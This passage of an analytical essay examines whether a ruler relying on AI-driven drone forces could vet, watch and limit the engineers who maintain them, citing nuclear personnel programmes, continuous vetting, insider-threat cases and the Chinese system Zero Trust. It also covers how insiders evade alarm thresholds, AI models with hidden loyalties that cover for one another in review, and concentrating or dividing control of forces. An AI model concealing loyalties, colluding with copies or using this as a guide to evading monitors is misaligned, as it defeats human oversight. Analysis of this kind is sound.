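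The military also applied its own standards loosely. At one site GAO examined 54 personnel files and found six people who had used drugs before joining, with no record of why officials had certified them anyway. The Army reinvestigated everyone in its most sensitive nuclear posts every five years, while the Navy had no such requirement. One office could apply the same standard to a staff of 300, so a ruler should find these failures easier to avoid.

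The programme's rules also allow suspension instead of dismissal. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), an official can suspend a person for up to three months at a time and a year in total, but someone more senior must approve permanent removal. A ruler could suspend and investigate his 48 suspects eight at a time, so that the work never stopped. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US government vetting, gives an average of 82 days for a high-risk background investigation. At that speed, six batches would take about 16 months, and the last eight suspects would keep their access for more than a year before being suspended.

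### Checking people continuously

Even a careful investigation examines a person's past, and loyalty can change with events. The National Research Council raised a similar objection about screening job applicants, noting that examiners have to infer future conduct from past conduct that may be quite different, as when they treat old drug use as a sign that someone will spy.

The US government has tried to deal with the problem by checking people more often. It used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. According to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*, that interval came to seem inadequate in a period of volatile finances and more foreign espionage. Under continuous vetting, which replaced the old system, computers search official records all the time and alert security staff when they find something. The main vetting agency,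 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

The new system has created a lot of work. ClearanceJobs reports that the backlog of initial investigations fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. It then grew to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though a chart in the council's main report shows 121,000 for the same quarter. The council attributes the growth to continuous-vetting alerts that need an investigator and a surge of new requests from agencies. Cases arising from alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

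Most continuous-vetting alerts turn out to be minor. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 92 per cent as low risk and 2 per cent, or some 10,000, as high risk. A defence contractor complained that unresolved alerts had kept some of its cleared employees from moving to new posts.

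A ruler with a small staff would avoid nearly all of this. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a recruitment site for people with clearances, calculates that continuous vetting yields about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, 300 maintainers would generate three or four alerts a quarter, and 5,000 officers would generate 56 or 57. Two investigators could probably look into every alert about the maintainers within days. The ruler also would not need a huge computer system. The US government has been developing one since 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019, but GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) describes repeated delays and unreliable cost estimates. The recent American evidence therefore supports the optimistic claim on speed and cost.

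The council's supplementary figures show little about whether constant checking finds disloyal people. They count alerts, cases and days, but don't include an estimate of how many spies the system catches or misses. In its main report, the council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

Record checks can reveal some changes in an engineer's life, such as an arrest, but they are unlikely to reveal that he turned against the ruler after the police fired on a crowd in his home town. A foreign government could also threaten the relatives of an engineer who was honest when he was hired, and the threat may leave no record.

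Many people may also turn disloyal at once if the ruler begins to look weak. Suppose a lost war raises the disloyal share of the 300 maintainers from one in a thousand to one in twenty, or 15 people. The test described above would catch 12 of them, leave 3 with access, and fail about 46 loyal people. About one in five of those who failed would be disloyal, a far higher share than in quiet times. But the ruler might not have time to run the test. Abrams notes that the US nuclear programme describes itself as a peacetime one whose procedures may be impractical in war.

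### Screening at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI already face part of the ruler's problem, since a few of their employees have access to systems that foreign governments want. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risks. In a filing to the US securities regulator, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

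According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

Hiring figures measure effort, and the companies have published little that would let an outsider judge results. In one discouraging case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If the allegation is true, either the company hired an agent or someone recruited him after he joined, and in the second case no check at hiring could have caught him. But OpenAI may not be a fair test of careful vetting. AsiaOne's *OpenAI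 employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. People who work with unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards would face the most rigorous vetting. A ruler could likewise examine the maintainers who hold the cryptographic keys far more closely than the repair crews.

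A dictator would face fewer legal obstacles to vetting engineers than an American company does. When a Californian employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone, state law requires the employer to disclose the nature of the inquiry and offer the person a copy of the findings. One security specialist told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A dictator can ignore such rules at home, but if he rents his AI from a Californian company, those rules may limit what the company can find out about the engineers he depends on.

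### What strict screening costs in talent

Excluding foreigners, like appointing only kin, leaves a ruler with fewer engineers to choose from. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, that excluding people by nationality shrinks a country's research capacity and drives talent elsewhere.

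On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. A ruler who suddenly barred foreigners from his control software might likewise lock out people who kept it running.

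Political tests narrow the choice further. The Soviet Union, according to Abrams, assigned demanding posts in its missile forces to intelligent recruits with "sound" political backgrounds, and Russians, barely half of the population, held most of the sensitive nuclear positions. A state with millions of conscripts could be that selective. Suppose instead that a country has 300 posts to fill and 1,000 engineers able to maintain an automated force, 70 per cent of them foreign. Excluding foreigners leaves 300. A political test that half of these fail leaves 150, and a screening test that wrongly fails 16 per cent of the rest leaves 126. The 70 per cent figure comes from a country that attracts unusually many foreign researchers, so a closed autocracy would lose fewer people by excluding foreigners, but it would probably start with fewer qualified engineers.

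The engineers who pass a political test may not be the loyal ones. The test measures what people are willing to profess, and an opportunist will profess anything that gets him the job. An engineer with firm principles may refuse to pretend, even if he would never sabotage the machines. Strict screening may also discourage able people from applying, which would worsen the loyalty–competence trade-off. The US council concedes that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, which is far less demanding than a dictator's might be.

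If the ruler had too few engineers, he would have a strong reason to waive the checks for those he could not replace, who would probably include the people with the deepest access to his machines.

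## Whether a few hundred technicians are easier to watch

A ruler who can't replace an engineer may have waived the checks on him, but can still watch him at work. Monitoring what people with access do from day to day may also reveal changes in loyalty that record checks miss.

A small staff takes fewer people to watch. If one watcher can follow the messages, visitors, travel and bank accounts of ten people, the ruler needs 30 watchers for 300 maintainers and 500 for 5,000 officers. Even with one watcher per maintainer, he would need only 300, still fewer than for the officers. Shared workplaces and digital records reduce the work further.

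### What a watcher can recognise

An officer preparing a coup meets other commanders without a good reason or moves troops towards the capital. Any policeman can recognise these acts as suspicious, and each person the officer approaches may report him.

A harmful change to control software may look exactly like the engineer's ordinary work. For example, he might change how long a machine keeps following its last order after it loses contact with headquarters. He could reasonably cite enemy jamming to justify a longer time, or the risk of accidents to justify a shorter one. The records show who made the change, when, and perhaps what reason he gave. But a watcher has to know how the machines behave and what the rest of the software does to tell whether the change would leave the palace undefended if communications failed one night.

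The effort this understanding takes depends much more on how much work there is to understand than on how many people do it. If 300 maintainers each make five changes a week, they make 75,000 in a working year of 50 weeks. At half an hour for each change, reading them all takes 37,500 hours, or about 21 people working full time. Halving the staff would save little reading time if the remaining engineers had to make the same changes to the same software. A ruler can easily pay 21 people, but they must be able to do the maintainers' job.

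### Experts watching experts

Nearly everyone who knows the system well enough to check it is a maintainer or used to be one. If the ruler appoints some of them to watch the others, he also has to worry about the reviewers' loyalty, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe a reviewer as easily as a programmer. A third group to check the reviewers would have the same weakness and would leave fewer engineers to do the work.

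Other kinds of guarding have the same problem. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected security failures from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations so that managers of nuclear sites could learn from them. They cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. They also describe Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001. He worked in counterintelligence, the part of the bureau that looks for spies, and could search the FBI's internal database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

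Maintainers may also control the records that a watcher relies on. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes what is probably the closest precedent, a theft from the network on which the agency's engineers built hacking tools. The network did not monitor its users, who shared administrators' passwords. The agency had let the owners of such systems decide "how or if they will police themselves". In spring 2016 an employee stole an estimated 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes of data, a range that is wide partly because the records were so poor. The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later, and the task force thought the agency might never have known if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet.

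The thief was a software developer who had also been one of the network's administrators. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024), the agency had already caught him giving himself back powers that it had withdrawn. His managers warned him and decided to take administrators' powers away from all the developers. But he had secretly kept a way in, and he used it to copy the whole archive and delete hundreds of log files that recorded users' activity. The agency had noticed that he was a risk, but its response did not remove his access in time and, according to the prosecutor, made him want revenge.

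A ruler doesn't need incorruptible watchers to limit the damage a disloyal engineer can do. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends separating duties, giving people no more access than their jobs require, keeping and auditing logs, and taking extra care with system administrators. In software work, separating duties usually includes having a second engineer review each change and preventing anyone from releasing a change alone. If nobody can both edit the code and alter the logs, a traitor also needs a careless or disloyal colleague. The ruler then depends less on his own judgement of the engineers and more on their willingness to check one another.

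These rules can fail even when nobody on the staff is disloyal. A bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, so in 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. More often, people skip the checks because they are busy. Bunn and Sagan found that managers bend security rules to meet deadlines, and the CIA's task force blamed the theft from the agency partly on a rush to build new tools. A ruler at war would be in at least as much of a hurry.

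### Warning signs that nobody acted on

Watching the engineers takes less expertise than reading their code. Any colleague can notice that an engineer has become bitter or has started spending more than he earns. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand, and 92 per cent of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute.

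These figures make the saboteurs look easier to spot in advance than they were, because the researchers started with people who had committed sabotage and looked back. If 30 of the ruler's 300 maintainers quarrel with a manager or miss a promotion in a year, probably none of them will sabotage anything. The organisations in the study had seen the warning signs and ignored them, and Bunn and Sagan's cases suggest several reasons why.

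After the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused, because she could not claim to be secular while removing guards of one religion from her house. The officer in charge of her security had prepared for an attack from outside. On 31 October two of the Sikh guards, one of them her personal favourite, killed her. The officials had no evidence against these two men, so their advice would have meant treating every Sikh guard as a suspect. But the case shows how affection and political needs can lead a leader to reject a precaution, and a ruler might make the same mistake with an engineer he has known for years.

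Evidence about a particular person can go unused too. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, after defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody removed him:

- Removing an officer took a great deal of time and effort, and the army wanted to keep psychiatrists.
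- His detailed files stayed at one base, and the army destroyed such files when an officer moved. The reviews that followed him were all positive.
- His supervisors knew that he would soon transfer to another base and become somebody else's problem.
- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.
- Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was following his emails to a foreign terrorist.

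A small staff would avoid some of these failures. One office could keep a complete file on each of 300 maintainers, and managers could not transfer a troublesome one elsewhere. But the shortage of specialists would probably be worse. A manager who reports his best engineer may lose him and then have to explain why the next update is late.

Hasan also spoke openly, which an engineer in a dictatorship would be foolish to do. When people risk prison for their opinions, they learn to pretend, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Their colleagues may keep quiet out of friendship, or denounce a rival to get his job. A dictator may therefore collect more reports than the US Army did but learn less from them.

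Some dangerous insiders have no hostile opinions to hide. According to Bunn and Sagan, the best evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at a US Army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He apparently wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, because his career and his vaccine depended on it. He had no sympathy with al-Qaeda and may not have meant to kill anyone. The case of Oleg Savchuk is closer to a maintainer's work. He allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that it needed better security and to earn a reward. An engineer who wanted a bigger budget could likewise stage a failure in the ruler's drones, and watchers looking for contact with the ruler's enemies would find none.

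### Letting AI do the watching

The usual reply is that AI can watch people more closely than any policeman can. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, observes that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't see everything their officials think or do. She argues that AI is reducing this protection by merging and analysing records once kept in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can find and punish officials they consider disloyal.

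Merging records by computer matters less for 300 maintainers, since a few clerks could do it by hand. Merged records may reveal an engineer who leaks documents or meets a journalist, but they are less useful against one who says a fault will take three more weeks to fix, because only someone who understands the fault can tell whether he is stalling.

China has tried a system of this kind on its own officials. Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (2019), a South China Morning Post report, describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative bidding for a government contract, estimated the chance of corruption, and alerted the authorities if the estimate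 passed a set level. Since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism, though most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

By early 2019, several of the 30 counties and cities in the trial had switched the system off. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for the officials it was monitoring. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from researchers on the project, who had reason to think well of it, and none of the local governments commented. Chen also reports that the system was poor at explaining its conclusions and that some officials questioned whether any law allowed it to read sensitive databases.

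The number of people caught is also hard to interpret without knowing how many officials the system wrongly suspected. China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees over roughly the same period. The trial covered about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area, and a proportional share of those cases would be about 14,000. The comparison is crude, because these were poor and remote places that may have had fewer officials than average, but it does not suggest that Zero Trust caught unusually many people.

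China has since returned to the idea. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in several tenders. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) reports that the system's alerts led authorities to several verified cases. Local resistance can therefore stop such a system in some places without ending a national government's interest in it.

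A ruler could use the same methods against a maintainer who takes bribes, at least if the money reaches an account or a relative that the state can see. Corruption is common enough to supply thousands of past cases, and party officials spent many hours labelling data to train Zero Trust to detect it. Disloyal code is a different problem because nobody has a comparable set of cases in which maintainers betrayed a ruler.

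An AI system that can write control software can probably review it too, and it could examine all 75,000 changes a year without getting tired. This is the best answer to the shortage of qualified watchers, because the ruler would no longer need to take all of them from the group he is watching. He would still have to decide how readily the system should flag a change as suspicious.

### How sensitive to make the alarm

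Any system that predicts danger needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. As with the polygraph, a lower threshold catches more real threats but accuses more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Better technology reduces both missed threats and false accusations, but they argue that it can't remove the choice, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

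Applied to the 75,000 software changes, with ten of them harmful, the choice might look like this. The detection rates are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes flagged | 3,750 (5%) | 75 (0.1%) |
| Harmful changes flagged | 9 | 4 |
| Harmful changes missed | 1 | 6 |
| Expert time, at two hours an alarm | about 7,500 hours | about 160 hours |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write about whole populations, for which a low threshold does great harm. During the pandemic, China's health-code system gave people a colour that determined whether they could travel, and it sent some into quarantine by mistake. Local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls helped cause the demonstrations of November 2022, and the government loosened its restrictions within weeks.

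A ruler with 300 maintainers could use the low threshold. About four experts could check every alarm, and each maintainer would have to explain a harmless change roughly once a month, which would be irritating but would not cause mass protests. A small staff is easier to watch in this respect, although the ruler would still miss one harmful change in ten and would need to find four experts he trusts.

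Those experts would also have to stay alert even though more than 99 per cent of the alarms were false. At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences, setting off several detectors, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. Bunn and Sagan report that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking alarms.

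Engineers are also better placed than most people to avoid an alarm. A frightened citizen may obey because he thinks the state sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. Maintainers are harder to bluff because many of them will know or can work out what the system detects. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, the staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, so every insider knew which day to choose for a theft.

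The threshold is unlikely to stay fixed. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle in which governments tighten controls at sensitive moments, then abruptly loosen them as the drawbacks mount. After a scare, a ruler might order his experts to question every unusual change, which would delay updates just when his forces needed them. He would then be under pressure to relax the rules, and a traitor could wait until he did.

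### Who maintains the watching system

Zero Trust depended on the people it monitored. Local governments could switch it off, and a disciplinary official in one county said nobody there supplied the data willingly, though a little pressure was usually enough. A system that monitors maintainers would similarly depend on engineers. Somebody has to retrain it, set its threshold and repair it, and that person could make it overlook a friend's work or his own. If maintainers also run the system, they can influence what the ruler learns about them.

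Using AI to check other AI doesn't avoid this difficulty. Forethought warns that secret loyalties may be hard to detect, and that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. If the ruler uses copies of one model to write and review his control software, the copies may share a hidden loyalty, and the reviewer may approve changes it should report.

The ruler might still gain if ten engineers maintained a system that watched the other 290, because he could guard those ten day and night and pay them enormously. He would be watching fewer people, but each could hide what many others did. He could protect himself better by buying two reviewing systems from separate suppliers and keeping their maintainers apart. If only one system flagged a change, he could see that they disagreed without understanding any code, but he would need an engineer to tell him which was right.

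## How much power one maintainer holds

Vetting and monitoring will both miss some disloyal engineers, so a ruler also has to know how much harm one of them could do alone. Leverage is the share of the force that one person can disable or redirect without anyone else's consent. A maintainer who can ground 400 of a ruler's 1,000 drones by himself has a leverage of 40 per cent.

### A colonel and a maintainer

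By this definition, a colonel has almost no leverage. He may command 3,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000, but without their help he can use only his own weapon. To turn them against the ruler, he needs his battalion commanders to pass on the order, then the company commanders, then the platoon commanders. If every officer had an 80 per cent chance of complying, whatever the others did, about half of the platoons would act (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), or about 1.5 per cent of the army. In practice the officers would watch one another, as Singh's research on coups suggests, so nearly all of the 3,000 might act, or hardly any.

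A software change needs no such agreement. Once it reaches the machines, they run it.

| | Colonel attempting a coup | Maintainer with deep access |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the force reached | His own unit, here 3% | Every machine that runs the software, up to 100% |
| Consent needed | Officers and soldiers at every level | None, or that of the colleagues who approve releases |
| Visibility | Meetings and troop movements that any policeman can recognise | Very little until the machines behave differently |
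| Speed | Hours to move troops, after weeks of persuasion | As long as the machines take to receive the change |
| Undoing it | Loyal forces have to persuade or defeat his troops | Engineers restore an earlier version, if they know which one is sound and the machines still accept it |

Engineers can sometimes undo a disloyal maintainer's sabotage in an afternoon, which is faster than anyone could restore a brigade's loyalty to the ruler. But a coup may be over by then, and the maintainer may understand the changes better than the engineers trying to reverse them.

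The maintainer in the table works under loose rules. If every release needed a second person's approval, his leverage would fall to zero because he could no longer act alone. The threshold for a betrayal, the smallest number of people who must act together for it to succeed, would rise from one to two. That is still far fewer than a colonel needs, and it would fall back to one if the second person approved releases without checking them carefully.

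### Stopping the machines and commanding them

A maintainer could use his leverage to disable the force, delay or distort what it does, or command it. He would need much more help for some of these than for others.

One maintainer could plausibly disable a drone force, because a serious fault in the software, communications or authentication of orders can ground the drones. But the ruler loses power only if somebody else is ready to move against him while they are grounded. Without such a rival, the engineer will probably be arrested and achieve nothing.

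A maintainer can even more easily delay an urgent repair, just by working badly. This requires nobody's consent and leaves no suspicious code behind.

Distortion means giving the machines, or the people who command them, a false picture of the world. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's staff rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officials break into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If officers mostly join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, that message could help the coup more than a battalion would. The officials need advanced hacking tools to break in, but someone who maintained the adviser would already have access.

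Human commanders don't reliably protect against distortion, because they depend on what the software shows them. Keating (2026) makes this point in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, using an incident involving AI and false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran.

Commanding the force is much harder. Whoever uses the machines has to give orders hour after hour, follow events in the streets, keep the machines fuelled and armed, and stop the other engineers from taking them back. That takes several people in different jobs, so one maintainer probably can't seize power by himself. He might still be able to hand control to a rival who already has a staff. The better the machines can act on broad orders, the smaller that staff needs to be.

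### How refusals contain a bad order

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) makes the fullest argument that automation concentrates control. Torges describes an army as a network of nodes, or decision points, through which orders flow downwards. Each commander breaks the order he receives into smaller ones, until an order to take an island becomes an order to steer one ship to a certain position. Subordinates have to accept their superiors' authority, or the parts of the army would work against each other.

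But a military unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse a plainly illegal one. So if a traitor or an impostor gains control of a high post, the people below him can stop his orders from spreading. Torges calls this independence a safety valve.

Automation removes the chance of human refusal one layer at a time. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, which replace human pilots who could have hesitated or refused. At the next level up, a human gives a lead machine a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and the machine divides it among a swarm. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop armies from automating each higher layer in turn, until one person commands a network that faithfully carries out every order, including a corrupted one.

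The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Suppose 100 pilots direct ten drones each. A plotter who needs half the drones has to win over 50 pilots. If four officers instead each direct a lead machine with 250 drones, he has to win over only two. Torges argues that, by default, this number falls with every human who leaves the chain. Outside attackers, the remaining insiders or the AI systems themselves could exploit this concentration of control.

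A maintainer can have power over a force without holding any post in its chain of command. A ruler might divide his machines among twelve commanders so that no one of them controls too many. But if all twelve send their orders through software that one engineer can change, a plotter may need to win over only the engineer. Counting commanders can therefore make a force look safer from a plot than it is.

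Torges overstates how safe today's armies are when he writes that no single mistake or illegal order can cause a catastrophe. Most of the men of Police Battalion 101 didn't refuse when they had the chance. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did better in 1983, when he decided not to alert his superiors after a warning system showed an apparent American missile launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, points out that he had only one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it. Another officer, or Petrov on a busier night, might have passed the warning on. Still, an unreliable safeguard is better than none, and Torges's comparison between many nodes and few doesn't depend on every soldier acting as Petrov did.

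He expects armies to concentrate control anyway, as a by-product of seeking more capability for less money. Once an enemy has automated, an army may have to do the same. Some military writing already favours integration. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that handling all kinds of data in a single architecture makes real-time decisions possible.

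### Safeguards taken from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to put overwhelming force under the control of a few people. Torges finds three kinds of safeguard in their practice that armies could adopt for AI:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It requires cryptographic proof of who sent an order and well-protected systems for sending it.
- Containment means that one compromised node causes a partial disaster instead of a total one. Designers limit how much of the force any node can reach and avoid a weakness that every unit shares.
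- Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves, including those from the top. Either more than one party has to agree before the force acts, or those lower down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

A ruler has good reason to want integrity and containment, because they protect his control of his force from hackers, rivals and faulty machines. But soundness restricts what he can do with that force, and Torges notes that a commander typically has to agree to such a restriction before anyone can introduce it.

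American practice fits this pattern. According to *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an online explainer, missile crews, submarine commanders and bomber crews all work under a two-person rule, and electronic locks protect the weapons. The president has to prove his identity with a code, but nobody else has to agree to his decision, and the defence secretary, who transmits the order, cannot veto it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a US doctrine that requires nuclear command to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, a list that does not include whether the order is wise or lawful.

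A serious argument for leaving the president unchecked is that some attacks would allow only minutes for a decision. A dictator who wants to disperse a crowd can't make that argument, but he has even less reason to let somebody overrule him. He would happily require two engineers to approve every update, since that restricts the engineers, but he would object if a judge had to approve his order to fire.

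A ruler would have another reason to worry about machines that refuse illegal orders. Maintainers would have to write down what counts as illegal and test whether the machines apply the rule correctly, so he might reasonably fear that he was giving his engineers a veto. But without such a check, a relative who stole his codes, or a general who captured them along with the palace, would gain a force that obeys without question. Most rulers would probably accept this risk, because the codes may never be stolen, while the check would restrict them every day.

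Even the safeguards that a ruler wants protect him less against maintainers than against outsiders. Cryptography can prove that an update came through the approved channel, but not that the person who approved it was loyal. Containment is more useful because it limits the damage even if nobody notices the traitor.

The nuclear comparison is weaker in two respects. A nuclear force almost never has to fire, so elaborate approval seldom delays it, but police drones would act every day. Nuclear systems can also run old software for decades, and the US Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Drone maintainers would have to keep changing the software to deal with new tactics and new jamming, and each change would give a traitor among them an opportunity.

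### What lowers leverage, and what it costs

A maintainer holds great power only if the system's designers allow it. They can reduce that power by dividing access, running different software in different units, and keeping people who can take over manually.

Dividing access is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies give staff different levels of access to their most advanced internal systems, based on need and perhaps security clearance, and set up two bodies to oversee how the company uses them. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished AI model and storing copies in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has since altered the model. It concedes that many security measures could slow the work. A ruler at war might have to wait an extra week for an urgent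 drone update.

Forethought also proposes dividing command, either by having small groups of weapons report to different officers or by requiring several people's approval before a large group can act. Autonomous weapons could have a simple off-switch that humans control remotely and that works even if the AI misbehaves. The switch would help a ruler if somebody turned the weapons against him, but whoever holds it can disable the force. If three people have to press it together, a lone traitor can't misuse it, but the ruler may not be able to find all three in an emergency.

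If different units run different software, one change no longer reaches every machine, and people may also find it easier to notice that something is wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models removes the variety of thinking that lets people see what those models miss. If one set of police drones reports a riot in an empty square and another set doesn't, the operator can tell that there is a problem.

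But drones on separate systems coordinate less well. A guest on Rodriguez's podcast argued that the dramatic change from military drones would come more from coordination than from the aircraft, because swarms could react together faster and on a larger scale than humans can. A ruler who divides his drones among incompatible systems gives up some of that advantage.

Manual fallback requires the most people. To keep 600 drones flying when the software fails, with one pilot for each and three shifts a day, a ruler needs 1,800 pilots, not counting cover for days off. They also have to practise, or they will be useless when he needs them. Because these pilots can refuse to fly, he would again depend on a force rather like the one he wanted to replace.

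Human control may also fail in the conditions where autonomous weapons are most useful. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, finds that autonomy is most valuable where commanders have to decide fast or communications are cut off. Those conditions also leave no human fail-safe. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. An approval step therefore reduces a maintainer's leverage only if the person approving has enough time to refuse.

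### One police force, built in two ways

Suppose a ruler controls his capital with 1,000 police drones and needs at least 600 of them working. He can run all of them on one shared system, or buy five systems from different suppliers, each with 200 drones and its own staff. A software team doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of drones it serves, so the shared system needs 300 maintainers and each separate one needs 200. Each maintainer costs $500,000 a year.

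| | One shared system | Five separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that one maintainer can ground | 1,000 | 200 |
| Drones still working | 0 | 800 |
| Maintainers who must act together to leave fewer than 600 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, if every release needs two people | 2 | 6 |
| Total maintainers | 300 | 1,000 |
| Annual cost of maintainers | $150 million | $500 million |

The ruler pays $350 million a year to raise the number of traitors needed from one to three. The three would also have to come from different staffs and find one another without the excuse of working together. The extra money also limits the damage from honest mistakes, since a faulty update grounds 200 drones instead of 1,000. But he now has 1,000 maintainers to vet and watch, which raises the chance that at least one is disloyal.

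The difference is larger if traitors want to command the drones. A group that gained full control of the shared system would command all 1,000, while a group that gained control of one separate system would command 200 and face the other 800.

Dividing the drones among separate systems contains a traitor only if the ruler can manage without the system he loses. Buying only two systems would be a waste for this purpose, because each would run 500 drones, and a traitor in either staff could leave the ruler with 500, too few to police the city. With three systems, it would take traitors in two of the staffs to leave him with too few. Alternatively, he could keep two systems and buy 200 more drones, so that either system could police the city with 600.

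The drones' position matters as well as their number. If all 200 drones around the palace run on the same system, one maintainer can remove the ruler's protection there, even though he maintains only 20 per cent of the whole force. If the ruler instead stationed 40 drones from each of the five systems at the palace, one maintainer could disable only 40 of them. But drones from five suppliers would then have to share the same few streets without colliding or misidentifying one another as intruders.

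Five systems may also be less separate than they look. If all five accept orders that one office signs with the same cryptographic key, a traitor in that office may be able to ground everything, and the ruler has gained very little from the $350 million he spent. The same is true if all five suppliers used one project's AI to design their systems.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing power through military systems is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about rogue AI, but most of the physical obstacles he describes would also face disloyal engineers.

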